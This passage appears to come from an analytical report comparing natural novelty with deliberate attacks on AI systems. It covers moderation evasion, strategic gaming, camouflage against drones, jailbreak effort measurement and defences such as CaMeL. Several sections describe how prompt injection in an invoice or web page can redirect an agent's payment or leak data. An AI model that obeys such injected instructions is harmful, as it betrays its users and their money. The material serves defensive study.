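The most detailed study of how offenders alter images, *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019), examined about four million images from two Chinese platforms, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo. It found 4,353 sexually explicit advertisements that the advertisers had altered to get past automatic moderation.

Like the people who restream boxing matches, these advertisers had no reason to hide their changes, because viewers only had to recognise the content and read the contact details. They used seven kinds of visible distortion, often more than one at a time:

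| Distortion | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Added noise | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the image | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 3.7% |
| Added texture | 3.0% |
| Transparency or overlaid images | 1.0% |

Four detectors, including commercial ones from Google and Baidu, each caught only 28.5% to 39.7% of the images that used these simple methods, and 35.6% of the images got past all four. The sample included only images that had evaded at least one of the detectors, so these rates don't apply to explicit images in general.

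Yuan and colleagues also searched for images with the nearly invisible, optimised changes that academic attacks use, and found none. To test their tool, they made 200 such images with a leading attack method, and the tool found 196. The advertisers had apparently settled on a set of ordinary editing effects that worked, without calculating the best change for any particular detector.

The advertisers still adapted in some ways. In the largest campaign, 1,238 of the 1,325 images were variations on one picture. Advertisers also replaced the names of messaging apps with slang, emojis or similar-sounding characters, and distorted QR codes. A common scanning program could not read 595 of 1,430 such codes, but they still worked in WeChat, the app that many customers would use. So the advertisers had found changes that interfered with detection but still let the intended audience use the ads, which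 is also the aim of an optimised attack.

The findings come from two platforms in one country, and cheap AI image editors did not exist in 2018. The findings are good evidence that real attackers may choose simple methods when those are enough, but poor evidence that attackers would keep using them against a much better detector, since the advertisers had little reason to try harder against any of the four detectors.

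### Applicants who change their scores

Some people who change their inputs are not trying to do harm. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that notices that children from homes with many books do well. If the school used this to select pupils, parents could buy an attic full of unread books. This would break no rule, but the school could no longer learn much about a child from the number of books at home.

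Hardt and colleagues describe the problem as a game with two moves. First, an organisation publishes a rule *f*, which gives +1 to applicants it accepts and −1 to those it rejects. Then an applicant with true features *x* presents the features *y* that maximise

*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*),

where *c*(*x*, *y*) is the cost of changing from *x* to *y*. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected applicant will change only if it costs less than 2. The organisation wants its decisions to be right about the applicants' original features.

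Suppose a bank wants to lend to people whose credit score is at least 600. A loan is worth €1,000 to each applicant, and each extra point costs €10 in cosmetic changes that don't make the person more likely to repay. With a cut-off of 600, everyone who starts above 500 gets a loan, because they can reach 600 for less than the loan is worth. A person at exactly 500 would gain nothing overall, and the model assumes that such people don't change their score.

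The bank can restore almost exactly the selection it wanted by raising the cut-off to 700, but honest applicants then have to pay:

| True score | Cut-off of 600 | Cut-off of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| 480 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 550 | Approved after spending €500 | Rejected |
| 620 | Approved at no cost | Approved after spending €800 |
| 680 | Approved at no cost | Approved after spending €200 |
| 720 | Approved at no cost | Approved at no cost |

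If scores are spread evenly between 600 and 700, good applicants in that range spend an average of €500 on changes that help neither them nor the bank. An applicant with a score of 650 who refuses to make cosmetic changes, or doesn't know about them, doesn't get the loan.

The solution also depends on everyone paying the same price per point. If some applicants can buy points for €5 each, they can gain up to 200, and those who start above 500 will pass the higher cut-off. Raising it to 800 would exclude those of them who start below 600, but it would also exclude honest applicants between 600 and 700 who have to pay the full price, so no single cut-off would select the right people.

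Hardt and colleagues prove that for a broad class of cost functions, including the one in this example, an efficient algorithm can get as close as desired to the best possible accuracy. For cost functions in general, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves, under a standard assumption about hard problems, that finding a rule that no small change would improve is also intractable in general.

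The same researchers tested their method on real spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and simulated how spammers would respond. They estimated how much a spammer would lose by changing each feature of a review. Removing a link to malicious software, for instance, would defeat the purpose of posting the review. Their method was more accurate than a standard classifier even when spammers altered their reviews only slightly to avoid detection and the estimates were somewhat wrong.

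Strategic classification can model sellers who want AI assistants to recommend their products, or authors who want a favourable review from an AI system. If a system rewards particular phrases, adding them takes almost no effort, so the theory predicts that nearly everyone who would otherwise be passed over will add them. Evidence that is hard to fake, such as a long history of sales to verified buyers, should hold up better. Similarly, a bank would do better to use features that are easy for reliable borrowers to acquire and hard for others than to keep raising its cut-off for credit.

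This kind of adversary is in some ways weaker than the one in worst-case theory. It makes one change, accepts the result, and stops if the change takes too much money or effort. But the whole population may act this way. A fraud team can hope that only a small share of the company's customers are criminals, whereas every applicant has a reason to look better.

### Hiding a jeep from a drone

Military opponents have more money and stronger motives than most fraudsters, but they may find it harder to control what a sensor receives. In a study for the research organisation RAND, Zhang and colleagues found many attacks on military AI infeasible, and they tested several of these attacks in practice.

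In one study, keeping a simple image classifier secret would not have protected it from attack. The classifier was right 73% of the time before the attack. An attacker with full knowledge of the model could reduce its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who knew neither its design nor its training data could still reduce it to 18% by building a substitute model, altering images to fool the substitute, and using the same images against the original.

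Researchers designed colourful patterns to hide a jeep from three object detectors. Detection fell almost to zero when they added the patterns to images digitally, but the attack was much harder to deliver physically. When they fixed printed versions to a real jeep and filmed it from a drone, the patterns confused the detectors at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the details. At realistic distances, an attacker might need a pattern the size of a football field.

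Zhang and colleagues add that even a pattern that worked in 99% of video frames would let the detector find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. They acknowledge that this figure depends on errors in different frames being independent. Consecutive frames look almost the same, so a pattern that hides the vehicle in one frame will probably hide it in the next. The calculation may therefore overstate the strength of the defence.

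Crude methods often did better than sophisticated ones. A system that identified speakers from recordings was right 82% of the time. An optimised attack reduced this to 70%, adding static reduced it to 56%, and slightly lowering the sampling rate reduced it to 32%. A real opponent would care only that the simple method worked, though the comparison is a little unfair to the optimised attack, which was designed to fool software that transcribes speech.

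The researchers also expect an attack to work only once after the defender discovers it, because the defender can retrain the model on examples. In one simulation, radar reflectors on top of vehicles reduced a detector's score from 57% to 32%, and retraining brought it back to 56%. The Go experiments are a reason for more caution, because KataGo also learned to beat each attack it had seen, but further search found variations that worked. Nobody in the radar experiment looked for a new arrangement of reflectors after the retraining.

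Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that academic researchers tend to start at the moment of the attack and ignore everything an attacker must do first. One of their examples is an attack on software that flags hospital staff who open patients' records without a good reason. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who makes extra requests to disguise the improper one. When the attacker had the complete access log, the attack hid 77% of the improper requests and all of the extra ones. With partial knowledge, it still hid 70% of the improper requests but only 25% of the extra ones.

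Even an attacker with partial knowledge had to know roughly 24,700 requests from a single week. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who worked all seven days would see about 140. The attacker would also need access to the detection model, and a hospital employee who asked for it would attract attention. Someone in the IT department might have access to both the requests and the model, but could probably bypass the model altogether.

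They conclude that defenders should watch for attackers' preparation as well as the attack itself. Many attacks need large numbers of unusual queries, which a company could notice and block. This should work well for a hospital, where few people have reason to query the detection model, but it will work less well for an online shop, where a fraudster can test the system with small purchases that look like ordinary ones.

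### Agents that read messages from strangers

Zhang and colleagues assumed that an opponent could not alter the digital input to a military system without first breaking into its network. An AI agent that reads email or browses the web accepts digital input from anyone, so an attacker can send a message or publish a page and the agent will receive the text exactly as written. Prompt injection therefore avoids the main obstacle in the jeep experiment.

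The need to prepare is also a weaker barrier. An attacker who suspects that a company's agent uses a commercial model can often pay for access to the same model and practise on it. If the agent uses an open model, the attacker can practise on a private copy. The company would then see none of the failed attempts. The PIPETTE experiments used about 250 attempts per task, which would be conspicuous if sent as emails to one person but not if run on the attacker's own computer.

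One injected text can also reach many agents, much as one kind of fraud can work at every bank that uses the same model. If an injection on a web page works 1% of the time and 10,000 agents read the page, about 100 of them will follow its instructions, with almost no extra effort from the attacker.

Success rates from experiments don't measure how often deployed agents are attacked or how much attackers gain. When an experimenter plants an injection in every task, the agent faces attacks far more often than it would for most users. To estimate the risk, a company would need to know how many injections reach its agents, how many of them work and what the agents can do afterwards. An attacker can gain much less from an agent that can only summarise a page than from one that can also make payments, so limits on permissions matter.

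### What it costs to adapt

Documented fraudsters and spammers adapt regularly, but mostly in crude ways. They vary a picture that already works, lower the amount of a payment or open another account. These changes do not require the complete knowledge that adversaries are assumed to have in theory, and they can be enough to make last month's accuracy a poor guide to current performance. But they also leave patterns that a defender can find, such as hundreds of versions of one image or thousands of old phone numbers with new email addresses.

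The hard part of an attack is often outside the AI system. In the largest campaign that Yuan and colleagues found, the advertisers used 1,314 accounts to reach 1,515 posts. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 accounts that had distributed the images on its platform. The advertisers could easily edit another picture, but they had to keep replacing accounts. Across both platforms, 1,676 of the accounts they used appeared to have been taken over from legitimate users.

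In some cases, computing the attack already took little time. Zhang and colleagues' optimised attack needed about one minute of computation for each second of audio. It was hard to make the attack work outside the laboratory, because background noise and radio transmission ruined it.

AI tools should lower the cost of some attacks much more than others. Suppose each attempt at payment fraud costs €1 for an account and a phone number, and €1 for the time to write a convincing story. If an AI system writes the story for €0.01, the total falls from €2 to €1.01, and the fraudster can afford about twice as many attempts. But if someone attacks AI agents through a web page that costs almost nothing to publish, writing is nearly the whole expense, so the same saving could pay for almost 100 times as many attempts.

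The small language model that wrote the PIPETTE study's successful adaptive attacks could run on an ordinary gaming computer, which supports the second part of this prediction. When searching for attacks takes so little computing power, a real attacker is more like the one in the theory, at least for systems that accept text from strangers. The same attacker would still need accounts, phone numbers and somewhere to send the money to attack a bank.

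## How the difference affects testing and granting autonomy

An online shop that wants an AI agent to issue refunds without supervision will probably start by checking how often the agent has made mistakes. A long enough record of good decisions is sufficient if unfamiliar cases and deliberate attacks are the same problem. If they are different problems, the shop also needs to know how hard it would be for someone to make the agent fail, and how much money it could lose before anyone noticed.

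### What a million clean trials show

Suppose the agent handles *n* test requests without a mistake. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time, set (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

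By the rule of three, a million trials without a failure support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 3 in a million. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications in more than 30 operations. After 100 operations without a particular complication, a surgeon can rule out, at the same confidence, only rates above about 3%.

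The trials have to be independent. If 1,000 customers each sent nearly the same request 1,000 times, the million requests might count as little more than 1,000 trials, and the limit on the failure rate would be about 3 in 1,000. The system also has to stay the same. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that a constant failure rate for a self-driving car assumes a finished version in unchanging conditions, whereas developers typically update the cars during road testing.

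The limit applies only to requests drawn from the same distribution as the trials. If a shift makes no kind of request more than *r* times as common as before, the failure rate can rise at most *r*-fold, and the limit becomes 3*r*/*n*. In *ChequeMark*'s stress test, clients with young accounts became about 3.7 times as common. A shift of that size would raise the limit from 3 to about 11 in a million, provided clients with accounts of each age behaved as before.

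An adversary can make *r* enormous. Qi and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to exploit a one-in-a-million accidental failure every time. A system with such a flaw has a 37% chance of passing a million ordinary trials. For this attacker, *r* and *n* are both a million, so 3*r*/*n* is 3. That sets no limit, because a failure rate can't exceed 1. The rule also fails for a completely new kind of honest request, since it never occurred in the trials, but the shop can collect examples of the new request and run more trials.

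Even without a distribution shift, a test that finds no failures is less informative when failures are rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this effect for tests of harmful answers from language models. Suppose evaluators think a model is equally likely to give harmful answers to 1% or 0.5% of prompts. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, the chance that the model has the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers that chance only to about 44%.

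### Measuring the effort an attack takes

A red team is a group that tries to make a system fail, as an attacker would. Its results are often reported as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that work, but this figure depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. If an attack works 1% of the time, an attacker who can try 250 times has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, so the same system could be reported as having a rate of 1% or 92%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when such rates can count as measurements of a system's safety.

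Reporting what the attacker needed, including time, money, skill and access to the system, is more useful than reporting a failure rate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its testers take to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, this time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. A failure rate would have hidden this improvement, because every system tested remained vulnerable.

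The effort needed to break a model also depends on what the attacker wants. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that AISI's testers needed five hours to get help with biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful content. Models whose parameters anyone can download were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. General ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance between models.

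Measuring the difficulty of an attack in money allows a direct comparison with what an attacker could gain. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably getting four leading models to assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attempts, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. A cost of $300 might protect a shop from someone who wants one free pair of shoes, but not from a gang that can repeat the attack. The first attacker may also publish the method, as happened with the attack on KataGo, so that others can use it for almost nothing.

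Effort figures go out of date as attackers' tools improve. Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2 December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had completed AISI's hardest simulation of a company's computer network. That test involved breaking into a network rather than fooling another AI system, so it is only indirect evidence. Still, an attack that took a skilled person seven hours last year may take much less human time now, so a company should record which tools its testers used.

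### When testers find nothing

A red team that finds no attack may have been unlucky or unskilled, or may have run out of time. Suppose the shop thinks there is a 50% chance that its refund agent has a weakness that real attackers could find. If the testers would find such a weakness 90% of the time, a clean result reduces that chance to about 9%. If they would find it only 5% of the time, the chance falls only to about 49%. The shop rarely knows which detection rate describes its testers.

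Kaur makes a similar point about comparing safe and unsafe models. If an attack campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failure provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed test of a rare harm. If the campaign would succeed equally often against both, its failure provides no evidence. The rates are illustrative, but they show why one good team can be more useful than thousands of fixed prompts, and why adding testers who use the same methods may achieve little.

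Many published tests are weaker than this. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations use a fixed attack, and defences typically do worse when attackers can refine their methods against the defended system. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites Nasr and colleagues (2025), who bypassed a combination of two well-known prompt injection defences every time, and 12 other defences with similar ease. The survey adds that few evaluations report how often a defence blocks legitimate actions. This matters because a defence that stops 95% of attacks is impractical if it also stops 40% of legitimate work.

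One way to judge a red team is to give it a system with a known weakness and see whether the team finds it. The National Academies recommend a similar test for monitoring software, in which testers deliberately make a model fail through a simulated backdoor (a hidden trigger that an attacker plants during training) and check whether the monitor detects the failure. A detection shows only that the monitor can catch failures like the planted one, but a report of no problems doesn't show even that by itself.

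### Limits on inputs and on damage

All 31 defences against adversarial inputs in a toolkit from IBM either filter the inputs or change the model, as Eykholt and colleagues observe. They argue for protecting the whole system around the model instead. Several ways of doing so don't require anyone to find or fix the model's errors:

| Measure | Against natural novelty | Against attack | Cost in usefulness |
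|---|---|---|---|
| Accept inputs only from authenticated sources | Little help, since a trusted source can send something new | Helps unless the attacker controls a trusted source | Excludes strangers with legitimate requests |
| Limit how often each source can submit inputs | Helps only with repeated errors | Slows the search for errors and their repetition | Delays heavy users |
| Limit what the system may do | Helps | Helps | Leaves some useful tasks to people |
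| Separate trusted instructions from untrusted data | Little help | Strong help against prompt injection | The agent finishes fewer tasks alone |
| Require human approval for irreversible acts | Helps if the reviewer notices the error | Helps if the attacker can't deceive the reviewer | Takes time and tires reviewers |

Authentication can prove who sent a message, but not that the message is honest or that the system will understand it. An authenticated customer may still phrase a refund request in an unfamiliar way, or send a payment that a fraudster talked them into.

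Rate limits slow an attacker's search. If each account can make five refund requests a month, an attacker who needs 250 attempts must use 50 accounts to finish in a month, or spend more than four years with one. That is a serious obstacle if accounts are expensive, but the limits don't slow someone who can practise on a private copy of the same model.

Permissions are more reliable because they limit the loss whatever caused the error. Suppose the shop pays 2,000 refunds a day, averaging €40, and the agent has passed a million realistic trials without a mistake. The shop lets it approve refunds of up to €100 each and €100,000 a day in total. If customers behave as they did in the trials, the agent will make at most about 0.006 mistakes a day, costing €0.60 on average. An attacker who finds a request that always works could take the full daily limit of €100,000. Someone who treats novelty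 and attack as one problem might approve the agent because of the €0.60 figure. The shop can reduce the possible loss from an attack by adding a limit for each customer or checking for unusual totals every hour.

If the attacker uses up the daily total, honest customers must wait for a person to handle their refunds. Limits can also be too broad to help. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that can send email but has no other access to the outside world. An injected instruction could still make it send sensitive data in an ordinary-looking email. The shop would have to control both which tools the agent can use and which data it can send to which recipients.

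### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to provide that control. It builds on an idea from the software developer Simon Willison, who proposed using one language model to plan and another to read untrusted material. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes the main steps. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a plumber's invoice that arrived by email:

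1. The planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: find the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment.
2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program. When it needs information from the invoice, it asks a second model, which can read the email but can't use any tools.
3. The interpreter stores the answers with tags that record where each one came from and who may see it.
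4. Before making the payment, the interpreter checks the tags against a written policy and either allows or blocks the action.

If an attacker hides an instruction in the invoice to forward the user's mailbox, the planning model never receives it, and the program has no step that forwards mail. If the hidden text instead gets the second model to return the attacker's account number, the program would make the payment as planned, but to the attacker. The tag shows that the number came from an email, so a policy can block payments to accounts the user didn't supply. But the same policy would also block payments for honest invoices, because their account numbers come from emails too.

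Estimates of this loss in usefulness vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections in the AgentDojo tests while completing a comparable share of tasks, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss comparatively modest. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss from designs of this kind at up to 30% of completed tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The modest estimates may therefore not apply to a bank that needs the full protection.

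Part of the disagreement is about whether to count human approvals. Kolluri and colleagues explain that earlier comparisons required protected agents to finish without human help, while effectively giving unprotected agents unlimited approvals. They made the comparison fairer by requiring approval for every consequential action of an ordinary agent, and for a protected agent's action only when it failed the policy check. With o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, the ordinary agent completed 24% of AgentDojo tasks without any approval, compared with 50% for FIDES, a design similar to CaMeL, and 59% for Prudentia, the researchers' own design. Separating instructions from data can therefore let an agent do more on its own at a company that would otherwise have a person approve every consequential step.

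Prudentia takes the policies into account when it plans. It can read untrusted text directly, but doing so restricts what it may do afterwards, so it avoids reading text it doesn't need. In a second set of tests on simulated websites, attackers diverted ordinary agents in 15% to 61% of cases but never diverted Prudentia. These tasks involved only posting a comment or voting for a post, which the agent could do without reading anything a stranger had written. Many real tasks, such as paying an invoice, depend on a stranger's text.

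CaMeL's protection also has gaps. Garby and colleagues show that a program can reveal a secret through a step it skips. Suppose it changes a public note only when a customer's balance is low. An unchanged note then reveals that the balance is high, but CaMeL marks the note as secret only if the change happens. They built an agent on a system with machine-checked proofs about how information can flow. In banking tests, the agent resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs and was about as useful as CaMeL running without policy checks.

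None of these designs does much to prevent errors on novel inputs. If the plumber's invoice uses an unfamiliar number format and the second model reads €1,500 as €15,000, every tag is correct and the policy may allow the payment. Kolluri and colleagues accept that their design can't prevent such misreadings, and conclude that it can replace human approval only as a defence against attack. A limit on the size of payments would help with both attacks and misreadings.

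### Human approval and its limits

A reviewer can catch an honest misreading as well as a fraud, so approval is most valuable for irreversible actions, such as sending money abroad or deleting the only copy of a file. But people who see many requests begin to approve them without careful thought, which is called confirmation fatigue. An attacker can exploit this by waiting for a busy day or making a harmful request look routine.

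Prudentia reduces interruptions by letting a user approve information instead of individual actions. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can check the email once and let the agent do all ten, where another agent might ask ten times. This gives the user more reason to read carefully, but a mistake also matters more, because the agent will trust any hidden instruction in the email that the user misses.

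Approval therefore needs its own tests. A company could add harmless test requests that should be rejected to reviewers' normal work and measure the share they approve. If that share rises with the number of requests they handle, reducing the workload may improve safety more than adding approval steps.

### Separate research programmes

In 2023 the US National Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures offered $20 million over two years for work on safe learning systems. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) stated that "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries is not in scope". The programme covered more than average accuracy, including resilience to extreme events and tests in "realistic (yet appropriately pessimistic)" environments, so its researchers could study the worst conditions that might arise naturally but not those an attacker would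 create.

DARPA had announced a programme on that second subject, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), four years earlier. DARPA (2019) described an altered stop sign that a machine-learning system read as a 45 mph speed limit, and wanted a new generation of defences to replace those built for specific, known attacks. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that DARPA had passed defensive tools from GARD to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

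DARPA's later programme, SABER, concentrates on testing. Its *SABER* page says that much research has dealt with natural shifts in data, but nobody has demonstrated the known attacks on AI in operational military settings. It concludes that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) sets out a 24-month plan for a red team to attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft in realistic exercises. These exercises should help to settle whether obstacles like those in the jeep experiment, where printed patterns stopped working at a distance, protect real systems or only defeat particular laboratory attacks.

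### Joining safety and security

Specialists in accidents and specialists in attacks need different skills, so separate programmes make some sense. But each group may assume the other has dealt with a risk. Qi and colleagues want organisations to include accidents and attacks in one risk-management process but assess them separately.

Qi and colleagues argue that the safety training and filters companies use to stop language models from giving harmful answers are useful because they reduce accidental harm, even if they fail against a determined attacker. Critics sometimes call these measures useless because attackers can get around them. Qi and colleagues cite a similar finding about image classifiers, where a defence that attackers had bypassed still improved performance on ordinary corruptions such as noise and blur. A company that judged every measure by its resistance to attack might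 discard cheap protection against accidents.

They also warn of the opposite mistake. In Meta's technical report on one of its 2023 language models, they found 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security", none of them about attacks on the AI. A reader could easily take the results on safety as evidence about both. The difference may also matter in court. A US company that used no safeguards could be liable for the harm its model causes, but it might not be liable if a user deliberately got around good safeguards.

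Medical devices show that a general duty to manage safety risks doesn't always make manufacturers consider attacks. The US Food and Drug Administration already had risk-management rules for devices, but Qi and colleagues report that it had to issue separate guidance on cybersecurity in 2014. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring manufacturers to address cybersecurity.

EASA's 2026 paper for aviation authorities and the United Nations regulation on driverless cars still focus on stated conditions. Manufacturers can include attacks in their evidence, but millions of ordinary kilometres would not show what happens when someone surrounds a car with cones. The Pentagon's January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons is more explicit. The National Academies note that it requires testing in "realistic operational conditions, including potential adversary action". A clean record from ordinary use,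 however long, can't satisfy that requirement.
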